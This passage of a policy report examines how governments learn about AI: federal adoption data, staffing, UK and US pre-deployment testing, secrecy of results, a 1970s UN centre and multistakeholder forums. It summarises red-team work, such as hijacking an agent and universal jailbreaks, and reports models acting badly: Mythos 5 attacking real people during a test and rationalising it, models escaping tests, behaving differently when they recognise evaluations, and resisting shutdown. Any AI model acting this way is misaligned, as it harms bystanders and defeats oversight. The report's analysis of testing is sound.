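Hiring is also harder for a small country. Frazier says the capital, computing power and talent for AI are in two countries, the United States and China. The Chinese government therefore has many of the people it needs within its borders. Bremmer points out that the Communist Party controls the companies, so it can presumably call on their staff without offering higher pay. Denmark has to attract specialists or train its own, and then keep them from leaving for California.

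### Governments as users of AI

Officials can also learn about AI by using it. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 American agencies in 2025, five times as many as in 2023, though some of the increase comes from clearer reporting rules. Of the uses whose stage agencies reported, nearly 60% had not moved past the pilot stage. Five large agencies accounted for more than half of all 2025 uses.

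*The AI Adoption Gap* argues that governments should adopt AI faster. If companies use AI to work faster and their regulators don't, the regulators will fall behind on everything from reading documents to spotting violations. They may then adopt AI in a hurry after a crisis, with little time for testing and less bargaining power over suppliers. Getting access can also be slow. IFP reports that the American agency that defends critical infrastructure from cyberattacks still couldn't use Mythos weeks after its release.

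But adopting AI can weaken a government. *The AI Adoption Gap* acknowledges that a supplier can use its position to evade oversight, and that officials may unknowingly rely on a system built to favour someone else's agenda. An agency that uses a company's model to analyse that company's safety documents should worry about these risks.

How much officials learn from using AI depends on who builds the systems. Contractors worked on 72% of the fully deployed systems for which agencies disclosed the developer. Projects still in preparation were split about evenly between contractors and in-house staff. Brookings suggests that newer projects may rely more on growing in-house skills, or that agencies may be able to build prototypes but not finish them. If the second explanation is right, these agencies are in the downward spiral that Schaake describes.

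### How much officials know

Budgets and headcounts are only indirect evidence of knowledge. Brookings gathered more direct evidence by interviewing current and former technologists at eight agencies. Some had bosses who supported experiments, but others described senior officials who didn't understand the technology or had no time to learn about it. Interviews like these show that the problem exists but don't measure how common it is, and technologists may be inclined to find their bosses ignorant.

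The agencies' incomplete records on their own AI systems also suggest that the government would find it hard to judge a company's safety records. In 2025 the agencies classed 445 of their uses of AI as "high-impact", meaning that the system's output is the principal basis for a consequential decision. They are supposed to document how they test and monitor such systems, but some of the required information was missing for more than 85% of those already in operation. Some of these agencies may have done the tests without documenting them.

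Just under 3% of the more than 56,000 technical vacancies that the federal government advertised from 2016 onwards mentioned AI skills, though the share rose to around 8% in 2024. *The AI Adoption Gap* found that private employers' adverts were four times as likely as public ones to be related to AI. Adverts don't measure how many existing staff have these skills, and an official can learn to question a company about its tests without holding an AI job.

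### How far the shortage is a choice

The Office of Technology Assessment advised Congress on science and technology until Congress stopped funding it in 1995. Johannes Bauer, a former chief economist at the US telecommunications regulator, told Broadband Breakfast that the country needs another such office for AI. Unlike the testing centre, it would work for lawmakers instead of the president. That difference became more important in June 2026, when the Supreme Court ended Congress's power to shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president (Caputo 2026, *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*). Congress can no longer make a new AI regulator independent in that way, but it can still hire its own advisers.

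The executive branch hired AI specialists and may then have lost many of them. After an order from President Biden in October 2023, the government expected to bring in around 250 by the summer of 2024, and it planned to hire another 500 over the following year. Then the Trump administration cut the federal workforce. Employees on probation, which can last up to three years, were the easiest to dismiss, and many of the AI specialists were new. Brookings could not establish how many of them left. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise, compared with 318 adverts mentioning AI skills in 2024 alone.

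Caputo notes that the government was shrinking its expert workforce just as it told agencies to adopt AI faster. He hopes AI can make up some of the loss by explaining technical material to judges and lawmakers and showing them which assumptions a decision rests on. But people would still need to notice when the AI's explanations are wrong.

On a more sceptical view, better funding would not solve the problem. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the scattered, fast-changing information they would need to write good detailed rules for a new technology. Dickinson would mostly leave AI to general laws, such as those on fraud and negligence, which courts apply case by case after something has gone wrong.

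The UK institute regularly tests whether a particular model can carry out a cyberattack, which is a much smaller task than predicting the future of an industry. Dickinson may still be right about detailed rules, and governments that write them too early often have to live with the results. Courts need technical knowledge too. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens as saying of technical cases, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Since 2024, American judges have no longer had to defer to an agency's reading of the law, so they have less help with cases that confuse them.

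The shortage is largely a choice in the United States, while Denmark can more reasonably say that it had none. Specialists are scarce everywhere, and no budget would have let the American centre hire everyone it wanted. But the sum in dispute is tens of millions of dollars, about what the country pays for a single fighter jet, and Congress kept the centre's funding flat for three years while the models it was supposed to test changed drastically.

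## What government testers have found out for themselves

Even on that budget, the US testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, according to the Miami Herald. The UK institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. Government testers have repeatedly found weaknesses in frontier models that the developers had missed, and these results are the best evidence against the claim that governments don't understand AI.

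### How a government test works

Governments test some models only after release. Pre-deployment testing, in which they examine a model before the public can use it, usually goes like this:

1. The government and the company sign a voluntary agreement. Anthropic and OpenAI first did so with the US centre in 2024 and have since renegotiated the terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
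2. The company gives the testers access. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that it may supply a model with weakened safeguards or none, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past them.
3. The testers work for a limited time. Under American rules from June 2026, they can have up to 30 days.
4. They measure what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Their methods include question sets that a computer marks, simulated networks for the model to attack, and trials of how much the model helps a human novice.
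5. They report their findings to the company, which fixes what it can. Sometimes they then attack the repaired version.
6. The company decides whether to release the model. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes the tests as a help with that decision. Neither the British nor the American testers can block a release.

### Flaws that the developers had missed

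In July 2025 the US centre tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer and the web on a person's behalf. The testers found two new flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). An attacker could have used them to take over the computer the agent was working on and impersonate the user on other websites. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other defences blocked them. They then got past those defences by also hijacking the agent, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

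The attack combined traditional hacking with newer ways of manipulating AI models, so the testers had to understand both. An official couldn't have learned this from a briefing.

The UK institute, or UK AISI, had begun a longer test in May 2025 of the safeguards meant to stop OpenAI's models from helping people misuse biology. The test continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers were looking for universal jailbreaks, single methods of getting a model to answer a whole range of forbidden requests. OpenAI gave them unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without some of the usual restrictions, and its internal rules on biological misuse. They could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for such misuse, and OpenAI switched off the system that would have banned their accounts.

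The two teams met about once a week. The testers attacked, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers attacked again. They produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded by changing its software, correcting how it enforced its rules and retraining some of its filters. OpenAI also put these safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, so the institute's staff were finding problems in safeguards that others had also tested. Towards the end the testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated methods that set off many alarms.

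Both governments also tested Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists several ways the testers got past early versions. Anthropic patched most of them individually, but one universal jailbreak exposed a more basic weakness, so the company restructured its safeguards. The testers also built an automated system that started from a weak attack and improved it until it worked.

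These stories come mainly from the two companies, which both published their accounts on 12 September 2025. They could have picked flaws they had already fixed and left out any they hadn't. But both NIST and UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* referred readers to the companies' accounts, so the two sides seem to agree about what happened. It's also hard to see why a company would invent flaws in its own product.

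The testers needed the companies' help. OpenAI points out that real attackers don't have the tools, information and conditions it gave the British team, and that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without them. Anthropic likewise found that government testers discovered more when it gave them deeper access. In these cases the officials had enough general technical knowledge to improve on the developers' work once the companies gave them the facts they lacked.

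### What the British tests have measured

UK AISI has also measured how quickly AI models are improving. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, brings together two years of tests. The institute normally ran each task ten times on each model.

| Type of task | Earlier success rate | Success rate in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking at the level of an apprentice | Just over 10% (early 2024) | 50% |
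| Software work that takes a person at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Simplified steps towards a model copying itself to other computers | 5% (2023) | 60% |

These figures no longer reflect what AI can do, but they show that a government was tracking the trend. Officials who read them had little reason to be shocked in 2026 that models were good at hacking.

In biology, the institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions. People with doctorates in relevant subjects scored 38%, and by 2025 the best models did up to 60% better. A model that answers questions well can't necessarily help somebody do something dangerous, so the institute also asked people who weren't experts to write a plan for a laboratory procedure with viruses. Those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan, compared with those who had only the internet. For example,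 if one in five people in the internet group had succeeded, just over half of the AI group would have.

Having a feasible plan is still far from having a weapon. But if a company tells a government that its model reveals nothing people couldn't find with a search engine, officials can answer with the results of this experiment, which few of them could have worked out by reading about AI.

The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested, but some took much more work than others. The expert effort needed for a jailbreak rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours. An official who knows this can ignore a promise that a safeguard is unbreakable and ask how many hours an expert would need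 to break it.

In 2026, the AI Security Institute compared the hacking ability of the best closed models with that of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Recent open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. This finding would be useful in a negotiation because a government that pays a high price for access to a closed model's hacking skills is paying for a lead of perhaps half a year, unless the gap widens again.

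The institute has also tested the monitoring systems that frontier developers use internally, which gives British officials at least a partial view of internal deployment. Governments otherwise learn very little about how developers deploy AI internally.

### What states know that companies don't

Governments know more than AI companies about some dangers. They keep the design of nuclear weapons secret, so a company can't lawfully get the information it needs to check whether its model reveals something dangerous. A government scientist with the right clearance can question the model and recognise a correct answer. Johnson, writing for the news site CyberScoop, reports that the US centre has tested whether models can help with biological and nuclear weapons, as well as with hacking.

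Companies know a great deal about cybersecurity, but intelligence agencies also know which methods foreign hackers use and which software flaws the agencies have kept secret. A tester with that knowledge can tell whether a model has found something new or repeated something already known. Anthropic names cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and the study of threats as areas where governments have special expertise. The UK institute also works with the country's National Cyber Security Centre.

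Governments have less of an advantage in biology. Much of the relevant knowledge is in universities, and a company can hire people with doctorates, as the UK institute did to set its benchmark. Intelligence agencies may know who is trying to build a biological weapon and what is holding them back, which would help testers choose the right questions. But companies can see what their users ask for.

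Governments can bargain with security tests based on state secrets, which companies can't buy from private firms. Companies therefore have a reason to let government testers in even when no law requires it. But the government's negotiators would have to know what their own intelligence agencies can offer, and Rusbridger's surveillance example suggests that politicians often don't know what those agencies are doing.

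### Testing by consent

The EU AI Office can demand access to a model, but the British and American testers mostly depend on companies agreeing to provide it. They don't need permission to test a model that anyone can download, but a company can refuse them access to a closed model before its release or give them less than they asked for.

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a more formal process without making it compulsory. According to the text in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it has these main parts:

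- Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for electronic spying, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
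- The developer and the government can choose those partners together. The aim is to let the organisations that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, strengthen their defences early.

The order explicitly says that this section doesn't authorise any compulsory licence or approval before release.

This process leaves large gaps. It covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify for being unusually good at biology. The 30 days come before a planned release, so a company could keep using a model internally without the 30-day period ever starting. A developer can also stay out without breaking any rule. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American system has little influence on what happens, but Johnson reports that the White House has made the US centre's work one of the main ways of deciding which models are a step change in capability.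 Both could be right, because officials may learn a lot from a test and still be unable to act on it.

Voluntary testing works reasonably well when it benefits the company. OpenAI and Anthropic got expert help with their security and could advertise it afterwards. Voluntary testing works worst when a developer expects a bad result, which is when the government most needs to see the model. However, the UK institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. This is some evidence that voluntary access can still produce unflattering reports.

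The testing may also be less voluntary than it seems. Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used other powers to restrict who could use Anthropic's newest models. A company that saw this would probably hesitate to turn the testers away.

### Should the results be secret?

The US centre used to publish what it found. After it and the UK institute tested OpenAI's o1 model in late 2024, it released an overview and a longer technical report, according to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The letter from the Office of Senator Budd cites an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, that the centre published in May 2026.

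Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that in June the administration told the centre to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the executive order. The pause was still in place in November, according to ABC News. The Commerce Department had also removed from its website, without explanation, a section about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. One of the centre's results still became public in July, when the UK institute published a joint assessment with the centre. It found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models at hacking.

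The testing framework that the order called for is secret too. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. After the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued, the government handed over 132 pages of records. The AI critic Gary Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, thought they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later refused to produce key documents, despite an agreement it made with Protect Democracy in September.

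Some of this secrecy has a reasonable security justification. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help criminals choose a model to misuse and foreign spies choose one to steal. If the tests draw on secret software flaws or on what the NSA knows about its opponents, publishing them would reveal that knowledge. A test also loses its value once developers can train their models on the questions. The UK institute publishes far more than the Americans do, but even it withholds the details of its most dangerous tasks.

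The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to secrecy partly because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch an error. There are also no published criteria for trusted partners, which makes it impossible to judge whether a firm deserved early access or was left out unfairly. The paper proposes having the assessments checked by research centres that already do secret work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would take extra time and money, but it would provide an independent check without publishing anything dangerous.

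Politicians from both parties have objected to the halt. The Republican senator Ted Budd argued that the centre should resume publishing to keep America competitive (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). In August the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) asked the Commerce Department for its specific reasons for the halt. He was also concerned that the centre had withheld findings on how Chinese models manipulate content.

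The security case for secrecy seems strong for the tests themselves and the details of successful attacks. It's much weaker for overall results, especially on a model like DeepSeek's, which China already knows well and anyone can download. It's weakest for the rules of procedure, because knowing how the government chooses a trusted partner wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack.

Secrecy also limits who benefits from the government's knowledge. Even if the NSA understands the newest models very well, a California official reading a company's risk summary or a member of Congress voting on an AI bill still depends on the companies' own accounts about as much as if the tests had never happened.

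### A test that reached real people

Government testers make serious mistakes too. In July 2026, the UK institute was testing how well Anthropic's Mythos 5 could hack. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, as it normally did at the time, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations.

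The institute had made much the same mistake as OpenAI, whose models also got out of a hacking test that summer. It published a report on the incident on 4 August and has since stopped giving models internet access by default in these tests. Being a government body didn't protect the institute from the problem, but its report gave the public a second account of such a failure, from an organisation that wasn't selling the model.

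The institute then tried to find out why the model had done this. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often concluded that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was especially marked in Mythos 5.

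This makes test results hard to interpret for everyone. If a model attacks someone in a simulation, the developer can say the model had detected that nobody involved was real. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence anyway, and the July incident is a good reason to agree.

Another problem for both companies and governments is that models often recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that this recognition shaped a substantive choice in 43% of its automated audits of Mythos 5.2, but objects that the company gave little idea of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

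## Bodies designed to teach governments to negotiate

Most governments have nobody who could run the kind of test in which the British institute made its mistake. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), an expert group set up by the United Nations, found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Few of them are likely to build their own testing institutes, but they could learn from a body that serves many governments.

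For a government that has to bargain with AI companies, four things about such a body matter most:

- whether it leaves the government with analysts of its own
- whether it supplies company-held facts
- whether it lets governments pool their bargaining power
- whether it is independent of company money

The clearest precedent is a UN office from the 1970s that had nothing to do with AI.

### A UN office for dealing with multinationals

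In 1971 the government of Chile's president, Salvador Allende, nationalised the country's American-owned copper mines. The next year Allende told the UN General Assembly that states were in a "direct confrontation" with large transnational corporations. *Launching the Archive of the UN Centre for Transnational Corporations* (Dao and Hammouri, 2026) describes how the UN formed a group of experts in 1972 and how its Economic and Social Council created the UN Centre on Transnational Corporations in August 1974. *United Nations Centre on Transnational Corporations* (Hamdani and Ruffing, 2015) dates the Centre from 1975 to 1992.

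The Centre worked for a commission of government representatives. UIA's *United Nations Commission on Transnational Corporations*, an entry in a directory of international organisations, lists strengthening developing countries in their dealings with transnational corporations as one of the commission's aims. The commission's *Report on the Sixteenth Session* (1990) has a chapter on "strengthening the negotiating capacity of developing countries". Better bargaining was therefore an explicit purpose of the Centre.

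The Centre offered governments three main services. It collected laws, contracts and studies, and kept files on individual companies. It advised governments on particular deals, especially in mining and oil. It also trained officials.

The contracts may have been the most useful part of the collection. A mining company may have negotiated in twenty countries, while the official it is negotiating with is handling a first mine. A contract the company signed elsewhere shows what terms it has accepted before, though not its costs. In the earlier example of the safety test, such a contract would serve the same purpose as the adviser's estimate of the company's cost.

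UNCTAD's *Technical cooperation activities* (1994) gives examples of the advice. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, had by then taken over the Centre's work. One government owned a mine outright and was bringing in a foreign partner. It gave up its right to royalties and profits tax in return for a half share in the project, and made three mistakes:

1. It agreed to the split before anyone had studied how profitable the mine would be, so it couldn't tell what the partner's half was worth.
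2. It seems to have counted the partner's loans to the project as investment. A partner that invests $20 million and lends another $80 million has not contributed $100 million, because the project has to pay the 80 back.
3. It guaranteed a full share of the project's loans, a risk it would not have run if it had simply taxed the mine.

In another case, a state agency in Asia negotiated a 51% share of a gold project but left the state exposed to guaranteeing all of the loans. Most officials had not read a dozen mining contracts, but someone who had would probably have spotted both governments' mistakes without any secret information.

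### Did the teaching work?

Between 1976 and 1991 the Centre held 261 workshops, seminars and round tables, which more than 7,000 officials attended. The Centre estimated that by 1991 its help had affected over 700 projects, worth about $25 billion. These figures measure how active the Centre was, but not how much governments gained from its advice or whether the workshops changed how officials negotiated. The $25 billion is the value of the investments themselves.

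Two of UNCTAD's examples are better evidence. After a West African country renegotiated some mining or oil contracts with the programme's help, its tax revenue rose by millions of dollars within months. In one country in Asia and the Pacific, which had relied on outside consultants, a resident legal adviser spent three years in the state solicitor's office teaching government lawyers to negotiate natural resource contracts. By the end of 1993 the country's own lawyers were fully involved in the negotiations.

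UNCTAD was describing its own programme here, and it named neither country. A rise in commodity prices could also have helped the West African country. Participants seem to have been very positive in questionnaires after the workshops, but people are usually polite about a course they have just attended. UNCTAD admitted that it was hard to separate the effect of its advice about investment laws from everything else that influences investors. In 1990 several delegations were still asking for an evaluation of the Centre's projects.

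Still, the adviser's three years in that office left the skill with people who worked for the state, which is what a government most needs from such a body. A consultant who negotiates a good contract, by contrast, takes the experience to the next client.

A good contract is also worth little if nobody checks that the company keeps to it. One African country had renegotiated a mineral venture and needed to make sure the company reported its sales honestly. Customs law already allowed inspections, but the government had nobody with the technical skill to carry them out. The programme designed a course for inspectors but could not find the money to run it. In a Caribbean country, tax audits of the major mines were several years behind because there were too few trained auditors. The latest audit had found that the mining companies were paying excessive management fees to their own affiliates.

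The same thing could easily happen with AI. A government might negotiate the right to see a developer's test results but have no one who can interpret them.

None of this was expensive. United Nations budget estimates put the Centre's budget at about $13 million for 1992 and 1993 combined, on top of individual governments' contributions to trust funds. Even allowing for inflation, that is not far from what the US testing centre gets now, though the UN Centre was supposed to serve the whole developing world.

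### Why the UN closed it

The Centre had another task besides teaching, which was to help draft a code of conduct for transnational corporations. This made it powerful enemies.

Some companies had started resisting before the Centre existed. Khan's *United Nations and its Interface with Transnational Corporations* recounts accusations by a Swiss campaign group, the Berne Declaration, which had obtained confidential papers from six Swiss multinationals, including Nestlé. Hans Schaffner, a former Swiss president, sat on the UN's expert group officially as a government representative, but he also worked for Sandoz, one of the six. According to the campaigners, the companies instructed him to delay a code, limit any further disclosure about their operations and reject any means of enforcement. If that failed, he was to steer the code towards international agencies sympathetic to the companies.

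Khan relies on the campaigners' own account, so some caution is warranted. But one would expect the second instruction from companies that knew how much their private information was worth.

Governments didn't agree about the code either. According to Dao and Hammouri, developing countries wanted national law to govern corporate property and international law to govern corporate conduct, while rich countries wanted the reverse. The Centre did not present a draft until 1983, and that draft included several versions of the disputed passages. By then many developing countries were deep in debt and needed foreign investors more than rules for them. The UN abandoned the code in 1992, and the Centre soon stopped being a separate body. UNCTAD dates its merger to 1993.

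Dao and Hammouri, who sympathise with the Centre's original aims, put most of the blame on business, Western governments and the Western press. That probably explains much of what happened, but the Centre's clients had also come to want different things. In 1990 one of the commission's main concerns was that developing countries were getting a shrinking share of the world's investment, and much of the advice in UNCTAD's 1994 report is about how to attract companies. The Centre had also lost many of its staff in 1989, which its director said had undermined its ability to do its job.

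The teaching was much less controversial than the code. Every delegation that spoke about it in 1990 called it important, and it survived the move to UNCTAD. But rich countries objected to some of the ways governments might use the skills. Several delegations thought screening and monitoring investments could discourage companies. The head of the Centre's advisory division replied that companies also monitored their agreements with governments.

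The training became friendlier to companies after the move. In 1993 Fiat was among the main sponsors of a public seminar on foreign investment in Latin America, and other multinationals took in 30 managers from an Asian country for up to a year and paid them a monthly stipend. This may have been good training in business, but it would be poorly suited to preparing someone to bargain against a company like Fiat.

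Of the four tests, the Centre did well on analysts and, for most of its existence, on independence from company money. It supplied some facts about companies, mostly from contracts and published sources rather than from inside the firms. It hardly pooled bargaining power. The code might have done that by stopping companies from playing one country off against another, but it failed.

An equivalent for AI could start by collecting the agreements that governments now sign with developers about testing, access and purchases. A ministry negotiating its first agreement would benefit from seeing what others had obtained. Governments would have to share the terms, however, and the US Commerce Department took down information about its own agreements, which suggests that some would refuse.

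### Forums where companies have a seat

Most of the newer bodies are multistakeholder. None of those below began with the stated aim of making governments better negotiators. Commentators who expect that of them are inferring it from broader aims such as good practice, cooperation or a shared evidence base.

| Body | Who takes part | Who pays | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partnership on AI (2016) | Companies, academics, civil society groups | Companies at first, later also foundations | Good practice and public understanding |
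| World Economic Forum technology centres (from 2017) | Forum staff and people on loan from governments and companies | Largely the Forum, which lives mainly on company fees | Designing and trying out rules for new technology |
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | Governments, with experts from science, industry and civil society | Member governments | Connecting AI research with practice |
| UN scientific panel (2025) | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | UN budget and voluntary gifts | Summarising the evidence on AI |
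| UN Global Dialogue (2025) | All UN members and other interested groups | UN budget and voluntary gifts | Discussing international cooperation |

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI. Suleyman was one of its first two chairs, which may help explain why he and Bremmer later used it as a model. The partnership gave half its board seats to people from outside the companies, but no governments were among its founders, and officials learn from it mainly by reading its publications. The best known is probably its 2023 guidance on releasing foundation models safely, which the UN panel cites. Officials can learn from that guidance what a careful developer ought to do, but not whether a particular developer did it.

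The World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly meeting at Davos, opened a technology governance centre in San Francisco in 2017 and added others in countries such as Japan and India. Governments can second officials to these centres, and those officials bring some of what they learn back to their governments. The Forum also worked with the British government on guidelines for buying AI, which Britain published in 2020. The guidelines included advice to avoid "black box" systems and dependence on a single supplier.

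That is the closest thing to negotiating advice these forums have produced, because it tells an official what to ask for before signing a contract. The weakness is that the companies whose products the official may later buy can also lend staff to the centres and help fund the Forum. A seconded official should probably hear the companies' views, but also needs to hear other views elsewhere.

The Global Partnership on AI received much less money from companies. Canada and France led its creation, and 14 countries and the European Union launched it in June 2020. Its experts worked in groups on subjects such as data and the future of work, with support from centres in Montreal and Paris. In 2024 it joined with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that already provided its secretariat, to form a partnership of 44 countries.

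The partnership existed to produce research and recommendations rather than joint demands, although its forty-four member governments could have formed a strong bargaining bloc. Its experts had no right to inspect a company's models. A member government with staff to read the reports could use them to improve its general technical knowledge.

### The UN's forty experts

The UN's scientific panel is closer to the old Centre, since it serves every government. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel's 40 members three-year terms, requires them to disclose conflicts of interest, and allows no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. It excludes military AI from the panel's remit.

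Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the UN chose the panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates. They first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. By comparison, the UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to complete each round of reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. A report on AI that took that long would be out of date before anyone read it, but working faster leaves less time for checking.

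The panel says part of its job is to "level the information playing field for policymakers worldwide". Its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, said that policymakers "must understand these systems" to act effectively, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). This is about as close as the panel comes to aiming to make governments better negotiators.

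The panel can help most with general technical knowledge and with questions that neither governments nor companies can yet answer. An official who reads its report learns that AI systems have violated safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. If a company promised that its agents would always follow instructions, the official could point out that the science does not support that promise.

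The General Assembly told the panel to analyse existing research, and gave it no power to demand documents or test a model, so the panel will normally not have results that developers haven't published. The United States, which has the most power to compel frontier developers, is also hostile to the panel. A US official quoted by the Inquirer said, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies", and objected that authoritarian governments might influence them.

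The panel is largely but not fully independent of companies. In its report, it thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic funder, for contributions. It lists no AI developers, although the rules would allow them to contribute if they did so publicly. But four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies, according to a Council on Foreign Relations piece by Tony Oweke, who had negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries. Oweke doubts that the panel can be shielded from the industry's influence.

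Four members can't outvote the other 36, and the panel would know less about frontier models without people who work on them. Each member has also promised not to take instructions from an employer or anyone else. But an employee on the panel presumably still has to keep the company's secrets, so the panel takes on a conflict of interest without getting the facts that might have justified it.

The panel may do more good through its members than through its reports. They include researchers from Burkina Faso, Ethiopia and Cabo Verde, countries that are unlikely to have a testing institute soon. If those governments call on them, each will have an adviser nearby who has spent three years weighing the evidence on AI, though the rules don't require governments to do so. When the General Assembly appointed the members, China urged them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to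 Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. But 40 part-time experts can't train the officials of 193 countries, and the panel's report says that closing the gap will take sustained investment.

### Two days in Geneva

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met on 6 and 7 July 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 people attended, from nearly 170 states. If everyone had spoken, seven hours of speeches a day would have given each person 12 seconds, so most of the value of such a meeting has to come from conversations outside the main hall.

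The official statements showed wide disagreement among governments. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the joint statement of China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, didn't mention human rights. Governments often called for some coordination of rules but said little about where to discuss the dangers AI poses to peace and security.

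They did share one interest. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access to AI, and the ability to set conditions on that access, as the theme that could lead to commitments. Countries would also have to agree on this before bargaining with a developer as a group. If a hundred countries insisted on seeing safety results before they let a model in, no developer would want to lose their combined market.

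The Dialogue is a long way from that, since it can't bind anyone and its first meeting produced no joint demand on companies. It next meets in New York in May 2027. Before then, the chairs have to consult governments and look for "common understandings" on priorities. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) urges them to use the scientific panel's work as a guide. Chatham House is pessimistic about the UN's role here because it thinks the UN lacks the speed and technical skill to keep up with AI, and that consensus tends to settle on whatever the least willing country will accept.

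But governments can pool bargaining power without everyone's consent. Twenty governments that had met in Geneva could agree on a common set of questions for developers and let the others join later.

### Who is really included

Critics say forums like these often include people in name only. In the Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), the Kenyan policy analyst Nanjira Sambuli argues that inviting someone from each category can become a "box-ticking exercise". The companies invited are usually the biggest, and the civil society groups are usually large international organisations with offices in capital cities. People whose attendance a company funds are unlikely to oppose it very hard. The important decisions may then be made in smaller, more exclusive meetings.

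Taking part also takes a lot of resources. Sambuli counts around 600 non-binding initiatives on technology governance, and says that just working out which of them deserve attention can be a full-time job. Trisha Ray, then at the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, argued in the Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021) that the language of the proceedings and the cost of attending repeatedly favour whoever has the most resources, which in AI means the companies.

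Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from the Partnership on AI in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed the attitude of its member companies. One resignation doesn't prove that the other members were wasting their time, but Access Now had seen the Partnership's work as a member and had little to gain by leaving.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that where governments run a forum, they still decide the agenda, conduct the negotiations and control what happens afterwards, however many other groups take part. This should reassure people who worry that companies are taking over international politics, but it also means that the smaller groups have little power. Because the commitments in question are non-binding, companies can mostly ignore them even though governments control the process. The EU's Code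 of Practice is different because it is tied to a law.

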